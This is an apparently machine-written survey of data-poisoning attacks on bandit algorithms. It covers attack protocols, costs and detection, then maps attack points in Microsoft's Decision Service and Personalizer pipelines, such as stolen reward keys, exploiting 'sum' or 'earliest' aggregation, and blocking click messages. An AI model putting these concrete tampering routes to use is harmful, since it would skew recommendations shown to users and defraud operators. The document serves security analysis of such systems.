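# When can an attacker change a bandit algorithm's rewards at will? The reward-manipulation threat model and real systems

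## What does the reward-manipulation threat model assume?

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses one of several options, receives a reward for the option it chose, and uses the rewards so far to choose better next time. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", which is why researchers call the options arms. A gambler in front of a row of slot machines can find out which one pays best only by playing. Thompson sampling, one of today's most popular bandit algorithms, dates from 1933 and was meant for clinical trials (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017, *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*). Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn and Netflix are among the companies that have used it since.

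A program that learns from recorded rewards can learn the wrong thing if someone tampers with the records. Theoretical work that began in 2018 shows that very little tampering can be enough. This work also assumes that the attacker has a great deal of power, and whether it applies to a real ad server or news site depends on how much of that power an outsider, or even an insider, could get.

### How a bandit algorithm learns

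*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a basic model with K arms and T rounds. In each round, the algorithm (the learner) picks one arm and receives a reward drawn at random from that arm's fixed distribution. On a news site, the arms are headlines, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not. The site gets no information about how that visitor would have reacted to a different headline. The learner therefore has to explore, which means trying arms that may turn out to be poor, as well as exploit what it already knows.

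Bandit algorithms are usually judged by regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. If μ* is the best arm's average reward and μ(a) is the average reward of the arm chosen in a given round, regret after T rounds is μ*·T minus the sum of the μ(a). A good algorithm keeps regret growing more slowly than T, which requires choosing inferior arms less and less often.

Suppose an ad server has shown each of two ads 1,000 times. The target, which is the ad an attacker wants the learner to choose, has received 20 clicks, a rate of 2%. The competitor has received 50, or 5%. If those are the true rates, the server loses an average of 0.03 clicks each time it shows the target instead of the competitor, which adds up to 30 clicks of regret over 1,000 showings. Three standard rules would choose the next ad as follows.

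Epsilon-greedy picks an arm at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. With ε at 10%, the competitor would get about 95% of the coming rounds and the target 5%. Many versions shrink ε over time, so random picks become rare.

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, gives each arm an index and picks the highest. For rewards between 0 and 1, Slivkins writes the index as

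average reward so far + √(2 log T / n)

where n is the number of times the learner has chosen that arm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty: it is large for arms with few tries and shrinks as the tries add up. If the server plans 100,000 rounds, the bonus after 1,000 showings is about 0.152 for either ad, so the indices are 0.202 for the competitor and 0.172 for the target. The competitor wins the next round. After roughly 550 more showings at the same click rate its bonus has shrunk enough for the target to get another try.

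Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true click rate, draws one random value from each distribution, and picks the arm with the highest draw. For clicks, these are beta distributions, whose two parameters roughly count successes and failures. A learner that started with a uniform prior would now have a beta(51, 951) distribution for the competitor and a beta(21, 981) for the target. These hardly overlap, so the learner would pick the target in well under one round in a thousand.

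All three rules work from averages or counts of recorded rewards and use no other evidence about which ad is better.

### The attack protocol

Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, placed an attacker between the learner and the world. Every round then runs like this:

1. The learner picks an arm.
2. The world produces the genuine reward, r⁰.
3. The attacker sees the arm and r⁰, and chooses a number α.
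4. The learner receives r = r⁰ − α and learns from that.

The attacker can choose any number for α. Zero leaves the reward unchanged, and a negative α raises it. In the two-ad example, a visitor clicks on the competitor's ad, the attacker subtracts 1, and the learner records that the ad was shown but not clicked. The learner does not know about the attacker. The attacker knows which algorithm the learner runs, but not the true average reward of any arm.

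The attack succeeds if the learner chooses the target arm in T − o(T) of T rounds, where o(T) is any quantity that becomes negligible relative to T as T grows. The learner may still choose other arms occasionally, but their share of the rounds must shrink towards zero. The attacker must also keep the attack cost low. This cost is the total change made to rewards, the sum of |α| over all rounds. Later papers, including *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024), made this second condition part of the definition by requiring the cost to be o(T) too, so that the average cost per round falls towards zero. Jun and colleagues proved a stronger result for epsilon-greedy and UCB, where the cost grows only with the logarithm of T, which doubles as T goes from a thousand to a million.

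This definition describes a trend over increasingly long runs. It does not show whether an attack would be profitable in an ad campaign of fixed length, and it leaves out the risk of getting caught.

### Five powers in one assumption

The protocol looks like a single assumption, "the attacker controls the reward", but it grants five powers. The attacker can:

1. see the chosen arm and its genuine reward;
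2. overwrite the records of real interactions;
3. do this in any round;
4. put in any value;
5. act before the learner updates, without anyone noticing.

Together these powers make up arbitrary reward manipulation, but in a working system they depend on different things. Seeing requires read access, overwriting requires write access, and acting in any round requires lasting access. An attacker can put in any value only if nothing checks the range. The last power depends on the update schedule and on who watches the data. Since 2018, researchers have also studied attackers who hold only some of these powers.

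An attacker who sees which ad the learner has chosen can change fewer rewards. This attacker needs to act only when the competitor's ad appears, which is rare once the attack takes hold. An attacker who must commit before the learner chooses has to lower the competitor's reward in every round, in case the learner chooses it. For this simple strategy, *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) compares the total change each attacker makes to the rewards over T rounds. The total can be as low as order log T for the attacker who sees the choice first, and it is of order T for the one who does not.

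An attacker can succeed without seeing which arms the learner chooses. *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, by Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy, describes an attacker that overwrites rewards only in the early rounds. It first sets every arm's reward to 0, so that all arms look equally bad and the learner keeps trying the good ones and recording zeros for them. For a second stretch of rounds, it sets the target arm's reward to 1 and keeps all others at 0, and then it stops tampering. The attacker tampers with only o(T) rounds and keeps every reward within the valid range of 0 to 1. UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling all end up choosing the target almost always, provided its true average reward is not too small.

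Observing the learner's choices and observing its rewards are separate assumptions. The attacker in *Learning to Attack* (2026) sees which arm the learner chose but has no access to rewards, and interferes with the learner's information about each arm instead.

An attacker can also interfere without overwriting rewards. In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Lai (2020) study an attacker who leaves the reward signal alone and changes the learner's chosen action before it is carried out. A more familiar method is to add records. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) consider control over every round unrealistic. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, they study an attacker who cannot change a real customer's rating but can submit fake ones. A fake user can rate any item at any time, whereas the 2018 attacker can alter only the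 reward of the arm that the learner has just chosen.

An attacker who can set a reward to any value may be able to do so only in some rounds. Guan, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack*, assume that the attacker tampers with each round with a certain probability and can change the reward by any amount. They built two algorithms whose regret still grows only as log T, as long as that probability stays below a fixed threshold. An attacker with unlimited values can therefore still fail against a learner designed for occasional tampering. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, assume an attacker who has no access once learning begins and can only add entries to the historical log from which a new system starts. They argue that keeping access throughout the learning process may be difficult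 or impossible.

In the two-ad example, an attacker who can record any value can push the competitor's average below the target's by altering one record. Suppose the competitor appears for the 1,001st time, nobody clicks, and the attacker records −30 instead of 0. The competitor's average drops from 5% to just under 2%. An attacker limited to genuine click values can record nothing lower than 0, and would have to erase every click in the next 1,500 or so showings to lower the average as far. Both attackers have the same access, but the second faces a check that rejects any value other than 0 or 1. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) describes an attacker roughly like the second, who sees the arm and its loss (a reward with the sign reversed) and can alter the loss before the learner receives it, but not arbitrarily.

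The 2018 protocol also assumes that the attacker can change each reward before the learner updates, which happens after every round. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018), a companion paper from the same group, points out that deployed systems often update in batches instead, several times an hour or overnight. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) models this as a buffer of arm–reward pairs that the attacker edits once, just before the learner reads it. Batching gives the attacker minutes or hours to change the data rather than moments, but it gives the operator the same time to inspect it. Changes made after the update don't affect the learner unless it reads the old records again.

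The 2018 model also assumes that the attack goes unnoticed. Wang, Wang and Wang dropped this assumption and tested a detector. Each time an arm is shown, the detector updates the arm's average reward and puts an interval around it that narrows as data accumulate. If all the rewards come from one fixed distribution, some value should lie inside every interval. If no value does, the detector raises an alarm, and the probability of a false alarm stays below a limit that the operator sets. The known attacks push an arm's later rewards far below its earlier ones, and the detector caught them easily in simulations.

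Those results concern unbounded rewards and apply poorly to clicks. With the standard noise setting for rewards between 0 and 1 and a 5% limit on false alarms, the formula gives a margin of nearly ten percentage points after 1,000 showings, so a fall in the competitor's recorded rate from 5% to 2% would not set off the alarm. Whether an attack stays hidden therefore depends on the kind of reward as well as on the attacker's skill.

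### Where the attacker would sit

Jun and colleagues describe where in a real system their attacker might be. Large companies split the work of a bandit algorithm among separate components for selecting the arm, collecting the reward signals, and updating the policy, which is the learner's current rule for choosing. The reward arrives later than the decision and by a different path, so a step called the reward join matches the two. Jun and colleagues suggest that the attacker could act during the reward join or afterwards, when the matched arm–reward data move to the component that updates the policy. They note that at either point the attacker has the chosen arm and the genuine reward, for the present round and for earlier ones.

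Both places are inside the operator's own systems. A website visitor or rival advertiser does not normally have access to them, and the paper does not describe how an attacker would get it. Ma and colleagues give a slightly more concrete scenario, in which the attacker sneaks into a news site's backend at night and alters the day's rewards before the policy update. This would require a break-in or an employee's involvement. An attacker with that access may well hold most of the five powers at once, so the 2018 model describes such an attacker reasonably well, but it describes outsiders much less well.

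Jun and colleagues motivate the model by pointing to the wide use of bandit algorithms for recommending news, displaying ads and allocating medical treatment. An attacker could make a news recommender always show readers of one political leaning articles that harden or change their views, or could keep an important article from certain users. In a clinical trial, an attacker could steer most patients towards one treatment or lead researchers to a wrong conclusion about whether it works.

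In the first two settings the reward is typically a click, which is either 0 or 1, and Slivkins's version of the medical example scores a treatment's effect between 0 and 1. Jun and colleagues assumed that α has no upper limit, and wrote at the end of their paper that bounded or discrete rewards would need a new analysis. Under these reward definitions, all three of their examples would need that analysis.

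## What can an attacker achieve who can set any reward, and what must they know?

An attacker with all five powers can make epsilon-greedy or UCB choose the target arm in almost every round, without knowing how good any arm is. Jun and colleagues reached this result in three steps, starting with an attacker who knows more than a real one would.

### Lowering the competitor's rewards

Suppose the attacker knows every arm's true average reward. In the two-ad example, the competitor's click rate is 5% and the target's is 2%. Each time the learner shows the competitor, the attacker subtracts slightly more than the gap of 0.03 from the reward, and it leaves the target's rewards unchanged. The competitor then appears to have a click rate just under 2%, so any competent learner settles on the target. Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack.

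The attack works because a learner whose regret grows as log T tries inferior arms only about log T times, and the attacker has made the competitor look inferior. The attacker changes the reward by a little over 0.03 on each of those tries and leaves rewards unchanged in the other rounds, so the total change also grows as log T.

An attacker who does not know the gap could guess it. In the constant attack, the attacker subtracts the same amount A whenever the learner chooses any arm other than the target. This succeeds only if A exceeds the largest gap between the target and a competitor. If A is 0.02, the competitor in the example still appears to earn 3%, so the learner keeps preferring it even though the attacker subtracts 0.02 at nearly every showing. Setting A to 0.5 works, but makes each change about 17 times as large as necessary.

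The adaptive attack needs no guess. The attacker keeps track of the averages, and each time the learner chooses a competitor, changes the reward by the smallest amount that makes this inequality true:

competitor's recorded average ≤ target's average − 2β(n)

Here n is the number of times the learner has chosen the target, and β(n) is a margin of error:

β(n) = √( (2σ²/n) · log(π²Kn²/3δ) )

K is the number of arms, σ measures the noise in the rewards, and δ is the risk of failure that the attacker accepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's genuine average stays within its margin β of the true mean for the whole run. The attacker never changes the target's rewards, so the target's average drifts towards its true mean as clicks come in. That average can fall by at most 2β, from β too high to β too low. A competitor that starts 2β below the target therefore stays below it until the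 learner next chooses that competitor, when the attacker can act again.

The two-ad example shows why the attacker needs this margin. The earlier single record of −30 puts the target just ahead, but two more showings of the target without a click would put the competitor back in front. With δ at 5% and the standard noise setting for rewards between 0 and 1, β is about 0.097. The inequality then requires the competitor's average to fall to about −17%, which takes a record of about −224. A click rate cannot be negative, so an attacker limited to genuine click values could not satisfy the inequality yet. If the target's rate stayed at 2%, the target would need about 143,000 showings before 2β shrank to 0.02.

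### Why the learner does not find its way back

A learner that explores should eventually discover that the competitor is better. Whether it does depends on how it explores.

Under the adaptive attack, the target always has the highest average, so epsilon-greedy shows the competitor only in its random picks, which the attacker cannot prevent. If the learner shrinks its exploration probability in proportion to 1/t, it picks the competitor only about log T times, and the attacker can correct the competitor's average after each pick while keeping the total change to the rewards small. The attacker does not need to know the exploration schedule. If the learner kept ε fixed at 10%, the competitor would get 5% of the rounds forever, so the target could never take nearly all of them, and the total change to the rewards would grow in proportion to T.

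UCB doesn't choose arms at random, but its uncertainty bonus eventually makes it try neglected arms again. Jun and colleagues' attacker therefore lowers competitors' average rewards by an additional margin, Δ₀. In the version of UCB they studied, the bonus is 3σ√(log t / n), where n is the number of times that arm has been chosen, and the learner can return to a competitor only while this bonus is larger than Δ₀. By round t, it has chosen each competitor at most 2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) log t times. The bonus is large enough to make UCB retry a good arm after a run of bad luck, but an attacker can push the arm's average much lower than bad luck would, and the bonus then takes a very long time to grow enough to offset the difference.

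In simulations with two arms, epsilon-greedy chose the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 rounds without it. UCB chose the target in all but 2 of 10 million rounds under attack, compared with 156 rounds without it. The attacker made a large change near the beginning of the UCB runs, and the total change to the rewards grew slowly after that. The genuine rewards followed normal distributions, which have no upper or lower limit, and the attacker could record any number.

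### How cheap the attack can get

For epsilon-greedy with shrinking exploration, the total change to rewards grows as log T multiplied by the sum of the gaps, plus a smaller term for noise. For UCB, it also grows as log T if the attacker sets Δ₀ to about the size of the noise. An attacker who knows T in advance can slow this growth to √(log T) by choosing a larger Δ₀. Jun and colleagues left open whether this was possible without knowing T.

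*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) proves that this is possible for both UCB and Thompson sampling. The attack pushes each competitor down by an extra margin that grows exponentially with the number of times the learner has chosen it, so the number of times the learner chooses each competitor grows only as log log T. In simulations of a million rounds, the learner never chose the competitor more than twice.

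With a gap of 1 between the arms and little noise, Zuo's attack on UCB changed rewards by a total of 2.4 over the million rounds, while Jun and colleagues' attack needed 129.4. The attack on Thompson sampling needed 13.9. A learner that chose the worse arm throughout would lose about a million in reward, so even the attack with the largest total change causes a loss thousands of times greater than that change.

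Zuo also proved that no attacker can do much better. If an attacker changes UCB's rewards by a total of less than about 0.22σ√(log T) plus the gap, then with 90% probability UCB will still choose the better of two arms in more than one round in 26. Epsilon-greedy takes larger changes to attack, because its random picks keep bringing in genuine rewards for the competing arm and the attacker has to cancel their effect. The total change must therefore grow at least as fast as log T, so Jun and colleagues' attack on epsilon-greedy is close to the best possible. Zuo also uses constant exploration as a defence.

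Zuo's attacker keeps all five powers and knows which algorithm the learner runs. The attack needs a smaller total change in rewards only because it uses that knowledge better. The lower bounds apply only to this total, not to the number of records changed. An earlier draft, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020), points out that an attacker who knows T can defeat UCB by making one large change to each competing arm's reward the first time the learner tries that arm.

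### When one record can hold any value

The attacks so far all use suppression, which means lowering the competitors' rewards. Promotion, which means raising the target's rewards, would also put the target on top, but it seems to require a far larger total change to the rewards. A successful attack makes the learner choose the target in almost every round, and under promotion the attacker has to add a little over 0.03 each time. That comes to about 3,000 over 100,000 showings, and the total keeps growing in proportion to T. Suppression changes a reward only when a competitor is shown, which is rare once the attack succeeds.

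Suppressing competitors also has a longer-lasting effect than boosting the target. A competitor's average changes only when the learner shows it, so once the learner stops showing it, the false low average remains. Every new showing of the target adds a genuine reward that dilutes an earlier boost. Jun and colleagues concluded that an attacker should lower competitors' rewards and leave the target's alone. This advice weakens when rewards have limits. Zeng and colleagues proved that for a target close to the lowest possible reward, the most efficient attacks on UCB using valid fake records must include some promotion of the target.

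Even when rewards can take any value, the advice depends on measuring an attack by the total change it makes to them. Suppose the attacker overwrites one of the target's records with a value slightly above 3,000. By the time the target has been shown 100,000 times, including the first 1,000, genuine clicks at a 2% rate have added about 2,000. The target's average is then (2,000 + 3,000) / 100,000, or 5%. The excess over 3,000 keeps the average just above the competitor's rate, and it was higher at every earlier point.

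This promotion changes rewards by about 3,000 in total, the same as adding 0.03 on 100,000 separate occasions, but the attacker acted only once. The change is 100 times as large as the single record of −30 that pulls the competitor below 2%. If the attacker can send any number to the system that logs rewards, each of these attacks takes one message, because a large number is no harder to send than a small one. Such an attacker cares about how many messages the system accepts and whether it checks the values, and the total change in rewards measures neither.

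The figures of −30 and 3,000 come from comparing averages without exploration bonuses, so they are too small for UCB. After a record of −30, UCB would soon return to the competitor, because the target's bonus shrinks with every showing while the competitor's slowly grows. With Jun and colleagues' UCB bonus, σ at 0.5, a run of 100,000 rounds and a steady 2% click rate for the target, the attacker would need a single record of about −175 to keep the competitor out to the end, or about 17,300 using promotion alone. One record is still enough, but either number would be obvious to anyone who looked at the log.

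### Doing without knowledge of the algorithm

Jun and colleagues' attacker has to know the learner's algorithm, a requirement Liu and Shroff removed. Their attacker estimates each competitor's gap from the genuine rewards seen so far, adds a margin of error for both arms, and subtracts the result whenever the learner chooses that competitor. This is the oracle attack with a cautious estimate in place of the true gap. The proof requires only that the learner's regret grows no faster than log T, a property designers want a bandit algorithm to have.

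This attacker still needs all five powers, and must change rewards more than one who knows the algorithm. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, Liu and Shroff's attack changed rewards slightly more than Jun and colleagues' attacks did against epsilon-greedy, and much more against UCB.

Liu and Shroff's batch attacker edits a buffer of stored rewards just before an update, so it can't act in every round but has the other four powers. Standard optimisation software can find the smallest sufficient edit. In 1,000 trials with five arms and 1,000 stored rewards, every attack succeeded. The square root of the summed squared changes was less than 10% of the same measure for the original rewards for epsilon-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB. Success means only that the learner is very likely to choose the target in the next round, but this is still useful to an attacker because a learner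 that updates in batches follows the same policy until the next update.

Liu and Shroff concluded that no good bandit algorithm can withstand an attacker who adapts to its choices, although Wang and colleagues have since designed algorithms that limit the damage according to the attacker's budget. The conclusion also assumes that the learner estimates each arm separately. Some learners instead use a linear formula to predict rewards from features that the arms share, such as an article's topic or length. If the target's features lie exactly halfway between those of two competitors, its predicted reward is always the average of theirs. Lowering the competitors' rewards therefore lowers the target's prediction too, and that prediction can never be higher than both of theirs.

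In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly when this kind of protection exists in linear Markov decision processes, where a learner makes a series of connected decisions. Linear bandits are the special case with only one decision. An attacker can steer the learner with a total change to the rewards that grows more slowly than T only if some set of weights in the formula leaves the target's predicted reward unchanged and puts every alternative strictly below it. If no such weights exist, the total change needed grows in proportion to T, even if the learner is a standard one with no defences and the attacker can see and rewrite every reward.

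### Doing without a view of the rounds

The observation-free attack of Xu and colleagues first makes every arm look worthless and then makes only the target look good. The attacker does not need to see the choices and rewards, act in whichever round they choose, or record whatever value they choose. They must still overwrite genuine rewards before the learner updates, without anyone noticing. They must also be able to do this for every arm, because they do not know which one the learner will pick.

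An attacker who gives up observation has to know more beforehand. To decide how long each stage should last, the attacker needs to know the learner's algorithm and the target's true average reward. Xu and colleagues also describe a version that estimates this average during the first stage, but the attacker then has to watch the genuine rewards and count how often the learner chooses the target, so this version again requires much of the observation that was given up.

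In the simulations, the better arm had a true average reward of 0.9 and the target arm 0.8. Over 50,000 rounds, tampering with rewards in the first 100 rounds was enough against UCB and Thompson sampling, and in the first 300 against epsilon-greedy. These conditions favour the attacker, because the target is nearly as good as the better arm and has a high average reward.

Click rates are usually much lower than 0.8. For UCB and Thompson sampling, the number of rounds in Xu and colleagues' guarantee grows as 1/μ², where μ is the target's true average, so going from 0.8 to a click rate of 0.02 multiplies it by 1,600. If the number needed in practice grew at the same rate, 100 rounds would become 160,000, more than three times the length of the experiment. Once the attacker stops, the target's average falls back towards 2%, and a competitor needs only a modest number of genuine clicks to overtake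 it. To prevent this, the attacker has to give each competitor enough zero rewards before stopping. An outsider who cannot watch the learner would therefore find a low-rate ad much harder to promote this way than the simulations suggest.

### Learners built for hostile rewards

Xu and colleagues' attack relies on the learner using average rewards. They note that Exp3, a well-known algorithm that doesn't use them, can withstand the attack. Exp3 belongs to a family designed for adversarial bandits, in which rewards need not come from any fixed distribution and an opponent may have chosen them in advance. It therefore seems a natural choice where manipulation is expected.

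Exp3 gives much less protection against an attacker who can see its choices. Ma and Zhou's *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* studies an attacker who has all of the five powers except the freedom to record any value. The learner receives losses between 0 and 1, where lower is better, and the altered losses must stay in that range. The attacker knows how fast the algorithm's regret grows, but not which algorithm it is.

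When the target's loss is always clearly below 1, the attacker sets the loss of every other arm to 1 and leaves the target's loss unchanged. Each time the learner chooses another arm, its regret grows. An algorithm that guarantees slow-growing regret can make that choice only rarely, so it must choose the target in almost every round. The guarantee compares the learner with the best arm according to the recorded losses, and the attacker decides which arm that is.

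Ma and Zhou tested this with a target whose loss was always 0.5 and a competitor whose loss was always 0. Over a million rounds, Exp3 chose the target 98.5% of the time under attack and 1.5% without it. Over 1,000 rounds, it chose the target only 81.5% of the time under attack. A version of Exp3 designed to withstand corrupted rewards still chose the target in 63% to 98% of a million rounds, depending on how much tampering its settings allowed for.

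These attacks require a much larger total change than the ones on UCB. The changes to Exp3's losses added up to about 14,500 over the million rounds. Ma and Zhou proved that an attacker who does not know the algorithm must make a total change that grows at least as fast as the square root of T against some learners with Exp3's regret rate. Exp3 explores more than UCB does, so the attacker has to step in more often.

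A target that often has the worst possible loss is even harder to promote, because the attacker cannot make other arms look worse than it. The attacker must also lower the target's reported loss, by an amount that shrinks over time. In a test where the target's loss was always 1 and the competitor's always 0, Exp3 chose the target in 92.4% of a million rounds, and the attacker changed the losses by a total of about 114,000.

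An ad with a 2% click rate is close to this harder case, since 98% of its showings get no click and so have a loss of 1. With the settings from that test, the attacker would record a loss of 0.9 instead of 1 for such a showing in round 10,000, which amounts to a tenth of a click. A system that accepts only 0 or 1 would reject the 0.9.

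## Where does a reward travel in a deployed system, and who can touch it?

A click passes through several machines before a learner uses it, and different people can access each one. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes one such system in detail, Microsoft's Decision Service, which ordered the news stories on the MSN homepage for tens of millions of users. It is a contextual bandit, meaning the learner also sees information about each visitor (the context), such as location and reading history.

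Microsoft later released a pilot version as a commercial product, Azure Personalizer, according to Microsoft Research's *Real World Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The company stopped accepting new Personalizer set-ups in September 2023 and announced in Microsoft's *Updates Archives* (2023) that it would retire the service on 1 October 2026. That date has passed, so Personalizer has probably closed, although a Microsoft product page that already listed much newer services still advertised it without a retirement notice. Microsoft's *Personalizer terminology* recommends moving to an open-source version called learning-loop, so similar pipelines may still run in customers' own systems.

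### From the click to the learner

Suppose the ad server in the two-ad example runs on this design. The learner picks the competitor's ad and gives the decision an event identifier, or event ID. The system logs the ID together with the context, the chosen arm and the probability with which the learner chose it. Then the visitor clicks, and the reward travels as follows:

1. The visitor's device registers the click. At MSN, the browser reported clicks directly to the Decision Service.
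2. The report crosses the network, normally encrypted.
3. A reward formula turns the visitor's behaviour into a number, such as 1 for a click. In Personalizer, the customer's own software does this before sending the number on. Other systems can collect raw events and calculate the reward later.
4. A collection endpoint, which is a web address that accepts reward messages, receives the number and the event ID.
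5. The reward join uses the ID to match the number to the logged decision.
6. The joined record goes to the learner, and a copy goes into storage.
7. The learner updates its model and sends the new version to the servers that choose ads.

At MSN, the join step waited 10 minutes for a click, and the servers received a new model every 5 minutes, so a false reward could start to influence the homepage about 15 minutes after the visit.

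The logged probability matters as much as the reward. The learners in the two-ad example compare plain averages, but the Decision Service estimates how well a policy would do by dividing each reward by the probability of the choice that produced it. This corrects for some arms being shown rarely. MSN picked a story at random 33% of the time. With ten stories to choose from, a story that was not the current favourite had a 3.3% chance of being picked, so a click on it counted as about 30 clicks, compared with about 1.4 for a click on the favourite.

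The same weighting applies to false clicks. An attacker who can edit joined records can also use it to increase a reward's weight without changing the reward. If the attacker leaves the reward at 1 and lowers the recorded probability to 0.001, the click counts as 1,000 in this estimate. Checking only the reward's range would not detect the change.

### The settings that decide an attacker's reach

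The Decision Service's sample reward message contains only a value and an event ID, which the join uses to look up the arm. To lower the competitor's reward, an attacker therefore needs the ID of a decision in which the learner chose the competitor. A visitor's browser has the IDs only for that visitor's own page views. If an application used easily guessed IDs, such as consecutive numbers, an outsider might be able to attach rewards to strangers' visits.

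The event ID also seeds the random numbers used for exploration, both in the Decision Service and, according to Microsoft, in Personalizer. This lets engineers repeat a past decision exactly. But an employee who controls how the application creates IDs, and who has a copy of the current model, could in principle steer choices without falsifying any reward, by trying IDs until one makes the learner explore the target.

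Personalizer requires a secret key to post a reward, according to Microsoft's *Events* reference page, whereas the 2016 sample message contains no key. Someone who steals the key can post rewards just as the customer's application does, until the key is replaced. The thief also needs event IDs, which the key does not reveal, but could perhaps get them from the same server or log that contained the key. Each Personalizer loop (one learner and its settings) has two keys, so a customer can switch to one and regenerate the other without downtime. Microsoft's *Personalizer frequently asked questions* recommends doing this regularly.

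An attacker can lower a reward without forging one, by blocking or delaying the message that reports it. Microsoft's *Configure Personalizer learning loop* explains that the customer sets how long Personalizer waits for a reward. If none arrives in that time, Personalizer records a default reward, normally 0. It logs rewards that arrive later, but the learner does not use them. Blocking the report of a click, or delaying it beyond the waiting time, therefore turns a 1 into a 0. In the two-ad example, blocking just over 60% of the competitor's clicks would push its recorded click rate from 5% to below 2%. In the log, a blocked message looks the same as a visitor who did not click, but a delayed one appears as a late reward.

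The blocker has to know which messages concern the competitor, because blocking 60% of all clicks would leave the competitor still ahead, at 2% to the target's 0.8%.

Blocking messages can also raise rewards when the messages report bad outcomes. One planned use of the Decision Service was to answer technical support questions, with a large negative reward whenever a customer asked for a human. If the default reward in such a system is 0 and the message about that request is blocked, the system records a reward of 0 for a useless answer instead of the large negative one.

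The timing of rewards can distort learning even when every reward is genuine and none is lost. Agarwal and colleagues took real MSN data and moved the clicks on the two most popular articles ahead of the rest, as if the join had released them immediately. The resulting policy's estimated performance in training was 1.3 times its performance on test data, and 1.7 times with a learner that gave new data constant weight. The Decision Service prevents this by holding every record for the full waiting time, but someone who controls the join could remove that protection.

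When several rewards arrive for the same event, Personalizer's customers can choose to add them up ("sum") or keep only the first ("earliest"). With "sum", an attacker who has the key and the event ID can cancel the reward for a click by sending −1 at any time before the waiting period ends. With "earliest", the attacker has to send a reward before the visitor clicks. Sending a 0 as soon as the competitor's ad appears is enough, because Personalizer then discards the reward for the click that follows. Either way, the attacker in effect overwrites a real user's reward without editing any record.

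It is less clear whether an attacker could send any number. Microsoft's general reference says the reward "should be" between −1 and 1, while Microsoft's *PersonalizerClientExtensions.Reward Method*, a page for programmers using its .NET tools, says it "must be". The terminology page gives a range of 0 to 1. None of these pages says that the service rejects or trims out-of-range values.

On Microsoft's help forum, a customer asked what would happen if several rewards added up to more than 1 or less than 0 (Rman-1501, 2023, *Sending negative reward score to Azure Personalizer*). A Microsoft employee replied, "based on my understanding", that the algorithm would consider the combined quality of the user's actions if the sum exceeded 1. The employee advised sending 0 instead of a negative score and mentioned no cap on the total. Microsoft stated a range, but its public documentation leaves open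 whether Personalizer enforced it.

If nothing checks the value, an attacker can create the single record of −30 that pulls the competitor below the target with one message. If the service checks each message but not the total, the attacker needs 30 messages of −1 for the same event, which "sum" adds up to −30. Even if the service strictly limits each record to between −1 and 1, the attacker could get the same result with 30 separate records of −1. That range is wider than clicks need, and a system limited to 0 and 1 would reject those records.

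### Which places give an attacker all five powers?

The table shows what an attacker could do from each point on the reward's path in a system like Personalizer. An attacker with access to one customer's reward code, the join or the stored data comes closest to the attacker in the 2018 model.

| Attacker's position | Sees the arm and genuine reward | Overwrites real rewards | Acts in any round | Sets any value | Acts before the update, unnoticed |
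|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One visitor's device | For that visitor only | That visitor's clicks | No | Only if the system accepts values from devices | Usually |
| Encrypted network | No | No, but can block messages | Only on the traffic it carries | No | Yes, but widespread blocking may show |
| Collection endpoint, with a stolen key | Not from the key alone | In effect, through "sum" or "earliest" | With the event IDs, until the key changes | Unclear | Yes, within the waiting time |
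| Customer's reward code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Subject to any check at the endpoint | Yes, unless someone reviews the code |
| Reward join | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a later step checks | Yes, unless someone compares the inputs |
| Stored data | Yes | Yes | For records still in storage | Yes, unless a later step checks | Only if the learner reads the records again |
| Learner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but can also change the model directly |

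An employee who maintains the reward code may have the easiest route. According to Microsoft's *How Personalizer works*, the customer determines the reward "based on your own business rules", so the employee can change the rule and affect every later reward. Microsoft warns that a reward based on the percentage of a video watched will probably favour short videos. Someone who wanted to promote short videos could introduce that formula, and the change would look like an ordinary product decision.

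Someone who steals a key has less access than its owner. The thief can post rewards but may not know which arm each event involved or whether the visitor clicked. A thief who can also read the application's traffic learns both and has nearly all five powers, though the question about the range remains open.

Stored rewards can still affect the model after an update. Personalizer retrains on all the data it still holds, and some changes to its settings trigger retraining on the last two days of data. An intruder who edits yesterday's rewards could therefore alter today's model. The Decision Service keeps its message queues for up to seven days. If its learner fails, it reloads the last saved model and rereads the later messages, so someone with access to the queue could change rewards before they are read again.

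Attackers on the network have a much harder time changing rewards. In *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, Garcelon, Rozière and colleagues first study an attacker who sits between the user and the website and can change the data they exchange, but they then say this attack may hardly be feasible in practice because authentication and encryption generally protect the connection. On an encrypted connection, the attacker cannot read the event ID, and the receiver would notice if a 1 were changed to a 0. The attacker can still drop messages, but has trouble telling which ones concern the competitor.

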